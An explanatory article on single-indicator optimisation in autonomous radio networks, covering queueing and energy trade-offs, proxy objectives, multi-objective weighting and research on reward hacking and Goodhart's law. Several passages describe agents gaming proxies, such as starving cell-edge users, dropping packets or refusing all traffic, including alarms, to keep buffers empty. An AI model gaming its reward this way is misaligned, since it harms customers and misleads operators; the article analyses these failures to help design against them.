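# Single-indicator optimisation in autonomous networks: how it degrades what is left out, and what multiple objectives and constraints can do

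## What a network agent optimises and what it leaves out

An autonomous network is a telecommunications network that software monitors and adjusts with little human involvement. An operator or its supplier builds the adjusting software, called an agent, to raise a quantity that the network already records, such as the amount of data delivered per second. The agent can raise that quantity and still leave the network worse. Packets can arrive too late to be useful, the electricity bill can climb, or people at the edge of a cell can lose their service, because the chosen quantity doesn't account for any of these. Much of the research on the problem concerns mobile networks, and most of the remedies involve scoring several quantities together or limiting how bad any of them may get.

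### The base station and what it shares out

A phone reaches the network through a base station, a radio site that serves nearby devices. Base stations and their radio equipment make up the radio access network (RAN). A base station shares out spectrum in resource blocks, each a narrow band of frequencies for a brief interval. *RAN Resource Slicing in 5G Using Multi-Agent Correlated Q-Learning* (2021) uses a configuration in which each block spans 12 subcarriers. Data for a phone waits in a transmit buffer, a queue in the base station's memory, until the scheduler assigns it some blocks. The scheduler is a program in the base station that does this roughly every millisecond. It follows a rule such as round robin, in which users take turns, or proportional fairness, which favours users whose radio conditions are currently good but corrects for how much each has recently received.

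Operators can also reserve blocks for one kind of traffic, called a slice. Three slices recur in the research: broadband for video and downloads, low-latency traffic for uses like vehicle control, and small regular messages from sensors and similar devices. In *PandORA* (2024), a framework for training and testing network agents, a base station can divide its 50 blocks among these slices in 16 ways. One option gives 36 blocks to broadband, 3 to the sensors and 11 to low-latency traffic; another gives them 6, 9 and 35. Every option adds up to 50, so one slice can gain blocks only if another loses them.

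When a network slice has too few resource blocks, its users' packets queue. *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026) describes a network in which each low-latency user generates 5.2 megabits per second and the slice can carry between 27 and 74 megabits per second, depending on how many blocks it holds. Eight users generate 41.6 megabits per second. At the smallest allocation, about 14.6 megabits more arrive every second than the slice can carry, so the queue grows and each new packet waits longer than the one before it.

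### From measurement to changed setting

Open RAN is a way of building radio networks in which standard interfaces let outside software read a base station's measurements and change its settings. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, places two controllers above the base stations. The slower controller handles decisions that can wait longer than a second, while the faster one runs control loops of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, using applications called xApps. *OpenRAN Gym* (Bonati, Polese and colleagues, 2022) describes both controllers and supplies open-source tools for testing agents on them.

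A loop begins when an xApp sends a subscription message to a base station. The base station then sends reports at a fixed interval, with figures such as throughput, packets sent and bytes waiting in the buffer. The xApp converts each report into a form its agent can use; in *PandORA*, an encoder compresses ten successive readings of three measurements into three numbers. The agent maps these to an action, such as giving the low-latency slice six more blocks and switching it to round robin. The xApp sends the action back in a control message, the base station changes its configuration while it runs, and the next report reflects the result. The xApp sets the division of blocks and the scheduling rule, while the scheduler decides which phone transmits in a given millisecond.

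Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually arrives at a policy, a rule that maps the state of the network to an action. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual notation: *s* for a state, *a* for an action, *r* for a reward and γ for the discount factor. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

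$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. *PandORA* compares agents with γ at 0.5 and at 0.99. A reward ten steps ahead keeps about a thousandth of its value under the first setting and about 90 per cent under the second.

The reward function is the formula that produces each *r*. In the basic set-up, the designer can express what counts as a good result only through this function and the choice of permitted actions. The O-RAN specifications, as Bonati and colleagues point out, forbid deploying models without prior offline training. An agent therefore first learns from logs of earlier traffic, and the reward function for that training can include only what was logged.

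### Who can measure what

Three quantities come up repeatedly. One is throughput, the number of bits delivered per second, which the base station can measure directly for each user and slice. A phone can also measure its own throughput, but its figure covers the whole path from the server, not only the radio link.

Latency is the time a packet takes to travel from source to destination. The base station is partway along the route and doesn't record when the packet leaves the source or reaches the destination. The application on the receiving device can record the arrival time, but that device belongs to the customer, not the operator.

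Energy use is the electricity the equipment consumes, in joules or kilowatt-hours. The operator is better placed to measure this because it owns the equipment and pays the bill, though that doesn't apply to the drain on customers' batteries. But an agent may not receive the figure; *PandORA*'s encoder, for example, takes in only throughput, buffer occupancy and packets sent.

The *true objective* is everything the operator wants from the network: video that does not stall, alarms that arrive on time, decent service both near the mast and far from it, and an acceptable power bill. Nobody has a formula for this, so the agent optimises a measurable quantity instead, called the *proxy objective*. For the broadband agent in *RAN Resource Slicing in 5G Using Multi-Agent Correlated Q-Learning*, the proxy is the sum of all broadband users' throughputs, which does not account for delay or for how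 evenly throughput is shared among users.

An *omitted indicator* is a quantity that the network records but the objective leaves out. A sample configuration file in *PandORA* contains an example. For each slice, the file has one list of the measurements the agent receives and another of those that count toward its reward. The broadband slice's buffer is only on the first list, so the agent receives the length of the broadband queue at every step, but no term in the reward depends on it.

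An *unmeasured quantity* is something the operator cares about but does not record, such as how often a customer's video stalls. *Modeling of Key Quality Indicators for End-to-End Network Management* (Herrera-García, Fortes and colleagues, 2019) explains why so much goes unmeasured. Operators could once judge how a service was performing by inspecting its traffic, but most services now encrypt that traffic. A monitoring application on the phone usually cannot read other applications' logs. Drive tests, in which staff travel around with test phones, do capture service quality but cost too much to run continuously. The paper also reports that a network's key performance indicators (KPIs, the numbers an operator records to judge it) very commonly look healthy while a particular service performs badly.

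They propose estimating the missing quantities from the recorded ones. On an indoor test network at the University of Málaga, they collected 9,000 samples of file downloads, with files from 1 kilobyte to 100 megabytes, four bandwidths and three levels of load. Two tree-based regression methods predicted total download time and average speed almost perfectly from signal readings, bandwidth, load and file size. Every method failed to predict the delay before the first content arrived, with an explained variance near zero. This is partly because the delay barely varied in these tests, which left little variance to explain. More importantly, the delay depended on the computing speed of the file server, which is outside the radio network, and radio measurements carry no information about it. The successful predictions also come from one small cell and one stationary device, so a busy street would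 be a harder test.

If the network already measures an indicator that the reward function leaves out, an operator can add it to the function or set a limit on it. Before an operator can do either for an unmeasured quantity, someone must find a way to record it or accept an estimate, which is another proxy.

### Bytes in place of milliseconds

Latency is the standard example of a proxy that is itself measured by a proxy. Customers want a service that responds promptly. Designers translate this into low end-to-end latency, which the base station cannot observe, so they substitute the number of bytes waiting in its transmit buffer. Bonati and colleagues state the substitution openly, and *PandORA* adopts it on the reasoning that a smaller buffer means lower latency. Tsampazi (2026), in *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, still reports buffer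 occupancy as the result for the low-latency slice. The choice is sensible because the number is available at the right place and on the right timescale, but it leaves out a good deal.

To begin with, bytes are not time. A queue of 10,000 bytes takes 80 milliseconds to clear at 1 megabit per second and 8 milliseconds at 10. The count also gives no indication of how long the oldest packet has been there, which is what matters to a service with a deadline. *Agentic Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Slicing* (2026) offers an alternative that a base station can compute for itself, a timer *D* for each user *u*:

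$$D_u(t+1) = \begin{cases} D_u(t) + \Delta t & \text{if } Q_u(t) - S_u(t) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *Q* is the backlog at the start of an interval, *S* is the amount the base station can send during the interval, and Δ*t* is the interval's length. The timer runs while any backlog remains and resets when the backlog clears. Comparing the timer with the deadline gives a rate of violations. This is closer to what a low-latency customer pays for, but it is an approximation too. The timer keeps running if the oldest packet leaves and a newer one remains, so it can overstate the wait.

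Averaging also hides differences between users. The reward in *PandORA* takes the mean over all users in a slice, so two users with 1,000 bytes each score the same as one with 2,000 and one with none. Medians can be uninformative too. In one set of *PandORA* experiments, the median buffer reading for the low-latency slice was zero under every configuration, so any difference between configurations would show up only in the rare high readings.

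Buffer occupancy also misses delays that arise outside the queue. *Joint Uplink and Downlink Resource Allocation Towards Energy-efficient Transmission for URLLC* (2023) breaks end-to-end latency into the uplink transmission, the wait in the base station's buffer, the downlink transmission and the backhaul, the link that connects base stations to the rest of the network. Buffer occupancy reflects only the wait in the buffer. *Towards Resilient 6G O-RAN* (2024) models latency as processing and transmission time only, with queueing excluded. An agent with buffer occupancy as its reward would have nothing to improve in that model, however slow the processors became. None of these models includes the server's own delay, which no method in Málaga could overcome.

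The number of bytes in a buffer can also fall for reasons that do not help the customer. The base station may discard packets, or traffic may never arrive because something failed earlier in the network.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies to telecom KPIs: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A short queue is decent evidence of low latency as long as nobody is working to shorten the queue. Once an agent searches thousands of settings for whatever shortens the queue most, it will also find settings that shorten the queue but leave latency unchanged or make it worse. Reinforcement learning researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy objective rises and the true objective falls. The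 next section covers formal work on when a proxy can be safe from this.

An agent can degrade what its formula leaves out without any deception or hidden aim. Suppose a base station has ten blocks to share between two users who both have data waiting. The user beside the mast gets 1 megabit per second from each block, and the user at the edge of the cell gets 0.2. An even split delivers 6 megabits per second in total, and giving every block to the nearer user delivers 10. An agent that maximises total throughput will therefore cut off the user at the edge, exactly as its formula specifies. The error lies in the choice of formula, which was made before training began.

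Agents built on large language models take their objectives in words, and they too can degrade what an objective leaves out. Chergui and colleagues give the example of a prompt to "maximize throughput at all costs", which can lead to a solution that ignores latency or fairness. They also hope that such agents will perceive the network directly, without proxies. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of the agents' inputs, which includes KPI time series, protocol traces, logs and maps. Better reasoning may well help an agent notice an omitted indicator, but it does not let the agent see inside a customer's encrypted video stream.

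### How autonomous networks are today

The damage a badly chosen objective can do depends partly on how many people check the resulting actions. The usual measure is a scale from TM Forum, an industry association of operators and suppliers. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) defines six levels, outlined below.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; staff carry out every dynamic task |
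| 1 | Assisted | Executes specific repetitive subtasks that staff set up beforehand |
| 2 | Partial | Runs closed loops for particular units under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes and adjusts itself in certain parts of the network |
| 4 | Highly autonomous | Makes decisions across several parts of the network, using prediction and continuous learning |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Runs closed loops across all services, domains and stages of a service's life |

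The industry is currently aiming for level 4 autonomy. At that level, according to Telecoms Tech News' *level 4 autonomous networks explained*, a person still sets the objective and the system works out how to meet it. Choosing the objective is therefore one of the last decisions left to people, who no longer make the step-by-step decisions that might have exposed a poor choice.

Few networks are highly autonomous yet. TM Forum's March 2026 report puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Of 125 respondents at 80 companies, 21 per cent placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. The companies rated themselves, and TM Forum concedes that its assessment tool is too subjective. The consultancy Accenture put 79 per cent of operators at Level 0 or 1. The two estimates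 differ so much that each is at best a rough guide.

The number of certificates for particular functions is growing faster. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports 53 Level 4 certifications across 20 providers, up from 15 across six, with 87 per cent of the certifications in Asia. Each covers a narrow task. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* describes one that the Malaysian operator DNB recently gained for handling three of five categories of radio-network fault, with a system that still includes human supervision. Repairing faults is also a different job from dividing resource blocks between slices, so the number of certificates is a poor measure of how many operators let an agent trade off throughput, latency and energy.

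## Theory: why raising one indicator can lower the others

Some trade-offs between throughput, latency and energy come from queueing and radio physics, and exist whatever software runs the network. Others arise because an agent's reward formula omits something that uses the same resource blocks, power or time as the quantity it rewards. Computer scientists and economists have proved general results about such omissions, but mostly for agents with far more freedom than one controlling a base station.

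### Delay near full capacity

The simplest standard model of a busy link is the M/M/1 queue. Packets arrive at random moments, a single transmitter sends them one at a time, the sending times vary randomly, and the buffer has no limit. If the link can send μ packets a second and λ packets arrive, the mean time a packet spends waiting and being sent is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} .$$

As long as λ stays below μ, every packet eventually gets through, so λ is also the throughput. For a link that can send 1,000 packets a second, the formula gives these values:

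| Throughput (packets/s) | Mean delay (ms) | Mean number of packets present |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1 |
| 900 | 10 | 9 |
| 990 | 100 | 99 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 999 |

Raising throughput by 10 per cent, from 900 to 990 packets a second, multiplies the delay by ten because the link needs spare capacity to recover from bursts. With room for 100 extra packets a second, it clears a backlog of ten in about a tenth of a second. With room for only 10 extra, this takes about a second, and another burst has probably arrived by then. Queues form below 1,000 packets a second only because the intervals between packets and the times needed to send them vary. Real traffic is often burstier than the model assumes.

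A real buffer also has a limit, which changes the form of the damage. Suppose there is room for 50 packets and 990 still arrive each second. The mean delay for packets that get in is then about 23 milliseconds instead of 100, but the link discards about 1.5 per cent of arrivals. An agent rewarded for a short queue would score better with the smaller buffer, whether or not the customer preferred lost packets to late ones. (Oversized buffers cause the opposite trouble, known as bufferbloat.)

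### What a higher rate costs in power

Spectral efficiency is the number of bits per second that a link carries in each hertz of spectrum. Shannon's formula gives its upper limit, η, in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the received signal divided by that of the noise:

$$\eta = \log_2(1 + \text{SNR}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{SNR} = 2^{\eta} - 1 .$$

The required signal-to-noise ratio is 15 at 4 bits per second per hertz and 255 at 8, which is 17 times as much. If the phone stays where it is and the noise doesn't change, the base station has to radiate 17 times the power to double the rate, so each bit takes 8.5 times the radiated energy. Doubling a lower rate takes a much smaller increase, and going from 1 to 2 only triples the power.

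An agent can move only a limited way along this curve, because base stations have a maximum transmit power and a fixed list of signal formats, and beyond the top format more power does not increase speed. Within those limits the curve is still steep, and the added power reaches neighbouring cells as interference, which lowers the SNR of other users' links. The formula also covers only radiated power, which is part of the total power the equipment draws.

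It leaves out queues, as does some research on energy. Li et al. (2015), in *Throughput–Delay Tradeoff in Interference-Free Wireless Networks with Guaranteed EE*, point out that static models of the trade-off between energy efficiency and spectral efficiency neglected delay and time-varying traffic.

### Energy against queue length

When traffic varies, a transmitter can save energy by waiting for good radio conditions, but the queue grows while it waits. *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs* (Neely, 2014) analyses this tradeoff for a single link. In each short time slot, the controller observes the queue *Q* and the number of packets ω that the channel could carry, then either transmits, using one unit of power, or stays silent.

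The method is called drift-plus-penalty. It takes half the square of the queue as a measure of congestion. The change in that measure over a slot is the drift, and the power spent is the penalty. In every slot the controller picks the action that minimises a bound on

$$\text{drift} + V \times \text{power},$$

where *V* is a number that the operator chooses. For this link the calculation reduces to a short rule: transmit if *Q* × ω is at least *V*. With *V* at 100, the controller transmits over a channel that can carry five packets once 20 are waiting. If the channel can carry only one, it holds off until 100 are waiting. Doubling *V* doubles both thresholds, so the link spends less power on poor channels and more packets wait.

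In general networks with many queues, the method keeps average power within a margin of the minimum that is proportional to 1/*V*, while the bound on the average queue grows in proportion to *V*. An earlier paper, *Energy Optimal Control for Time-Varying Wireless Networks* (2006), shows the same kind of trade-off for a method that doesn't require traffic rates or channel statistics in advance. *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization* (2010) extends the guarantees from expected averages to the averages of individual runs, if extreme values are rare enough.

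A better controller can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. To use only the minimum power, the link would have to send data at exactly the rate at which it arrives, and its average queue would typically be infinite, as in the M/M/1 formula when λ equals μ. Neely cites a result by Berry and Gallager for links on which each extra unit of power adds less speed than the last, as under Shannon's formula. Any controller within ε of minimum power on such a link has an average queue of at least the order of √(1/ε), even if it is given all the probabilities. Coming a hundred times closer to the minimum therefore means a queue roughly ten times longer. On the on-off link, the queue can grow more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/ε, and Neely proves that drift-plus-penalty achieves this.

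The square-root law also assumes that the link delivers every packet. Neely (2006), in *Intelligent Packet Dropping for Optimal Energy-Delay Tradeoffs in Wireless Downlinks*, finds that dropping even a small fraction of packets dramatically changes the tradeoff between energy and delay. As with the small buffer, a third quantity worsens, in this case the share of packets delivered. The theory does not fix the value of *V*, the weight on energy against delay, but in practice an operator cannot raise it indefinitely because a finite buffer would overflow.

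### Omitted attributes and a shared budget

The physical results describe particular pairs of indicators, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to any quantity that an objective leaves out. In the model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, such as speed or fairness, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The agent's proxy objective depends on only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on a common budget, so the agent cannot keep raising one without eventually lowering another, and each has a minimum value.

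Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof is that otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed budget to raise a rewarded one and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a base station has ten resource blocks, of which two carry broadband, two carry low-latency traffic and six are idle. The operator values a broadband block at 1 and a low-latency block at 2, but the agent's reward counts only broadband blocks. The agent first assigns the six idle blocks to broadband, which raises the operator's total from 6 to 12. It then reassigns the two low-latency blocks to broadband, and the total drops to 10. This is still higher than at the start, but lower than if the agent had stopped when the idle blocks ran out.

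Reaching the floor may be tolerable, as it is here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the two conditions under which optimisation drives utility below any given level. The first is that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the budget it uses and some technical conditions are met. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor. They illustrate the pattern with a recommender system that has four attributes, two of them in its proxy. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two they choose.

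The theorem requires that outcomes can fall very low, which limits what it implies for networks. One published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS summarises the result as roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The NeurIPS meta-review records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. A base station choosing among 16 divisions of its blocks can't make an allocation arbitrarily bad, and an operator can look up the worst of the 16 in advance.

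But outcomes can keep getting worse even when the settings are bounded. At its smallest allocation, the low-latency slice described earlier carries only 27 of the 41.6 megabits arriving each second. After ten seconds at that setting, the queue would hold 146 megabits, if the buffer is large enough, and a packet at the back would wait more than five seconds. The allocation reaches its minimum immediately, but the delay keeps growing. Capping the buffer would stop that growth, but the excess packets would be lost.

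The exchange argument applies equally to an omitted indicator and an unmeasured quantity, since the agent gains nothing from protecting either. The operator can see a fall in the omitted indicator but not in the unmeasured quantity.

### Pay and unmeasured work

Economists met a version of this problem in employment contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose the economics of incomplete contracts, agreements that do not cover every outcome, as a framework for the equivalent problem in AI. A closely related model comes from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure, and therefore pay for, only one. The best bonus per unit of measured output is

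$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)} .$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as effort on it increases, and *C*₁₂ describes how much more tiring it becomes with effort on the other task. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the employee dislikes risk (*r*).

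The numerator matters most for networks. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, the best bonus is zero. Any positive bonus would draw effort away from the unmeasured task, losing more value there than it added on the measured one. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who may neglect curiosity and clear thinking because no test measures them.

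A software agent doesn't tire and need not dislike risk, so parts of the formula have no counterpart here. The cross-term still applies, because blocks given to one slice are unavailable to another. Flat pay transfers badly as a remedy because it relies on employees doing some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. A constant reward makes every action equally good to a learning agent, so the agent can't learn which to prefer. The nearest equivalent is to let a fixed scheduling rule control the setting instead of the agent. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, but two agents on one base station would still compete for the same 50 blocks.

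### When a proxy is hackable

Neither model so far covers a proxy that includes everything but ranks outcomes slightly wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that does. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the true objective and *J*₂(π) for its total under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if two available policies π and π′ exist such that

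$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') .$$

In words, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true objective.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses a cleaning robot to show that leaving things out of a proxy is sometimes safe. A house has three rooms, and cleaning each is worth 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, it can be hacked, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included. Throughput seems unlikely to matter as much as latency, energy and fairness combined, so a proxy that rewards only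 throughput would probably fail this test.

The main theorem sets a much stricter condition when the agent may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. The same holds if the agent is limited to policies that score nearly optimally, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

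An agent that can mix settings may be able to hack a proxy, raising it while lowering the true objective, even when the proxy ranks the individual settings correctly. Suppose a base station has three settings that score 10, 6 and 0 on throughput and 10, 3 and 0 on the operator's true objective. Both scores rank the settings in the same order, so an agent that must pick one setting and keep it cannot hack the proxy. But an agent that divides its time equally between the best and worst settings averages 5 on both scores. Switching from this mixture to the middle setting raises throughput from 5 to 6 and lowers the true score from 5 to 3.

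Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. This result is more encouraging for networks, because their agents often choose from a short list of settings. With traffic held fixed, 16 ways of dividing the blocks give 120 pairs, few enough to check one by one. However, the theorem does not imply that throughput is one of the unhackable proxies. Checking the pairs also requires a true score for each setting, and an operator can calculate only the part of that score that depends on recorded indicators.

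Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is arguably too strict a standard. A single reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever encounter it, and they describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. For a network engineer, the theorem means that the choice of proxy alone almost never rules out harm. The size and likelihood of the harm depend on the policies that training reaches.

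### When more optimisation starts to hurt

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small decision problems, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and drew a true reward and a second reward at random for each. They blended the two rewards to make a series of proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, then trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as the pressure increased.

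That figure is not an estimate of the risk for a mobile network, because it counts drops of any size and engineers do not choose rewards at random. It does show that the pattern can occur without unusual conditions, though most imperfect proxies in these tests caused no such drop. The effect was milder for short-sighted agents, those with a low discount factor γ.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The descriptions of all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and any reward function is a fixed direction in that space. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it meets a side, then along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, training raises both at first,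 but the movement along the side may lower the true reward.

The ten-block example follows the same pattern. While idle blocks remain, the agent moves freely and the operator's total rises from 6 to 12. The limit of ten blocks corresponds to the side of the solid, and moving along it lowers the total to 10. The limits on a network's settings therefore cap the damage, but the damage also begins when the agent reaches them. On a fully loaded base station, the agent starts at the limit, so there is no harmless first stage.

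This picture leads to a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training ends once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy. In the ten-block example, broadband rises by 1 per unit of distance while idle blocks remain and by 0.71 along the side. The true angle is about 63 degrees, so the threshold is 0.89 and training stops when the agent reaches the side. An operator who wrongly believed the angle was at most 40 degrees would set the threshold at 0.64 and let the agent continue.

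In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall. The harder part for an operator is probably estimating the angle θ, which requires an independent way to evaluate the true objective, and if that were easy the operator would have used it as the reward.

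A nearly right proxy can still lead an agent to miss its goal entirely, even though smaller angles made drops less likely in these experiments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example. An agent can reach a goal worth a large reward *M*, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way to the goal, it passes through an intermediate state with no value of its own. If the proxy gives that state a reward of just *M*/20, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there forever, because the small steady reward adds up to more than the large rare one. The example is built to be a worst case, while Karwowski and colleagues measured frequencies over random rewards, so the two findings are compatible. Networks also combine rare events that matter a great deal, such as emergency alarms, with steady indicators, such as an empty buffer.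 An agent able to refuse traffic could keep the buffer empty all day by refusing everything, including the alarms.

### When raising one indicator does no harm

These results also point to situations in which a single indicator is good enough, at least for a while.

Spare capacity is the most common reason that raising one indicator does little harm to the others. On a link that can send 1,000 packets a second, raising throughput from 500 to 600 packets a second adds half a millisecond of delay. Raising it from 900 to 990, a slightly smaller increase, adds 90 milliseconds. An agent that raises throughput at half load therefore adds almost no latency. It may still increase energy use, because spreading traffic over idle equipment can prevent the network from switching that equipment off. Spare capacity also disappears at busy hours, so a reward that looked harmless in a night-time trial needs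 another test under load.

Raising one indicator also does no harm when the others improve with it. Throughput and energy use can improve together despite Shannon's formula. Suppose a transmitter radiates 1 watt at 4 bits per second per hertz and 17 watts at 8, and its electronics draw another 100 watts whenever it is on. A file that takes ten seconds to send at the lower rate uses 1,010 joules. At the higher rate it takes five seconds and uses 585 joules, provided the equipment then switches off. If the electronics draw only 5 watts, the file uses 60 joules at the lower rate and 110 at the higher. The two rates use the same energy when the electronics draw 15 watts, so two sites running the same agent could see opposite effects if their electronics draw different amounts of power.

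A correlation between two indicators in past records is weaker evidence than it looks, because the records cover only the settings that the old scheduler used, and the agent will try others. To be certain that raising one indicator will not lower the other, both would have to rank every available policy the same way, which is Skalse and colleagues' condition for an unhackable proxy (leaving constant rewards aside). If there are only a few settings, an operator can test this directly for any pair of recorded indicators.

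A badly configured network can also improve one indicator without worsening the others, for example by assigning the idle blocks. Such a network is below the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no indicator can improve without another getting worse. But an agent with a single indicator has no reason to prefer these changes. If it can choose any allocation in one step, it may go straight from two broadband blocks to ten, skipping the harmless allocations in between. Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee for the first stretch assumes that training moves gradually.

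Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some neighbourhood of the starting point, a higher proxy score means higher utility if two conditions hold. The attributes in the proxy must be the ones that currently bring the person the most utility per unit of shared budget, and the agent must not waste resources by lowering an omitted attribute when no rewarded one gains. As the network changes, other attributes become the most valuable, so a person has to keep updating the proxy, and the agent must not leave that neighbourhood between updates. If an operator reviewed an xApp's objective once a day, the xApp would make between 86,400 and 8.64 million decisions between reviews, and the guarantee would hold only if something else limited how far those decisions could move the network.

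## Theory: combining several indicators in one objective

An operator that cares about several recorded indicators can include all of them in the agent's objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists throughput, latency, reliability and energy efficiency among the often competing requirements on a modern radio access network. A standard reinforcement-learning agent needs a single number after each action, so its designer has to combine the indicators into one score. The most common way is a weighted sum, which multiplies each indicator by a weight and adds the results.

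### Weights and scales

For indicators *f*₁ to *f*ₘ with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, the score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i f_i .$$

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, require positive weights that sum to 1, and define each weight as the amount that one unit of its indicator contributes to the score. The result therefore depends on the units. Suppose a designer measures throughput in bits per second and latency in milliseconds, and gives each a weight of one half, with latency counting negatively. In the low-latency slice described earlier, going from the smallest allocation to the largest raises capacity from 27 to 74 megabits per second, which can increase the score by as much as 23.5 million. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to ten milliseconds increases it by only 4,995. An agent using this formula would behave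 almost exactly like one rewarded for throughput alone.

The usual fix is to rescale each indicator to run from 0 at its worst value to 1 at its best. Someone still has to choose those worst and best values, and the choice affects how the agent trades one indicator against another. With throughput on a range of 0 to 100 megabits per second, latency on a range of 0 to 100 milliseconds and equal weights, the agent will accept up to 1 millisecond of extra delay for each extra megabit per second. If the designer widens the latency range to 1,000 milliseconds to allow for occasional long delays, the agent will accept up to 10 milliseconds for the same gain, even with the same weights.

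A common scale lets a designer cap how much one term can matter. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies information-search agents rather than networks, scores both the final answer and the progress of the search between 0 and 1. It gives search progress a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, however well each search went. It also describes a way to compare candidate weights without further training, by applying them to saved runs (3,840 in the main sample) and counting how often each weight reverses the ranking of two attempts. An operator could do the same with network logs, but only for the settings the logs cover.

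### A weight as an exchange rate

The M/M/1 link from the previous section, which can send 1,000 packets a second, shows exactly what a weight decides. Let the agent choose the throughput λ to maximise

$$\lambda - b\,W = \lambda - \frac{b}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where *W* is again the mean delay, in seconds, and μ the capacity. The weight *b* is the number of packets per second that the operator would give up to avoid one second of mean delay. At the best setting, one more packet per second adds as much to the first term as it takes away through the second:

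$$1 = \frac{b}{(\mu - \lambda)^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu - \lambda = \sqrt{b} .$$

The agent leaves spare capacity equal to the square root of *b*.

| Weight on delay, *b* | Spare capacity (packets/s) | Throughput (packets/s) | Mean delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 200 | 800 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 990 | 100 |

Reducing *b* from 10,000 to 100 moves the link from 900 to 990 packets a second, the step described earlier that greatly increases delay. Halving the delay from 10 milliseconds to 5 requires quadrupling *b*. Hayes and colleagues warn that, in general, doubling the reward for an outcome need not double the outcome. Designers commonly respond by training an agent, looking at what it does, adjusting the weights and training again, which Hayes and colleagues call a "semi-blind manual process". Designers can end up with a setting that looks acceptable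 without having tried a much better one.

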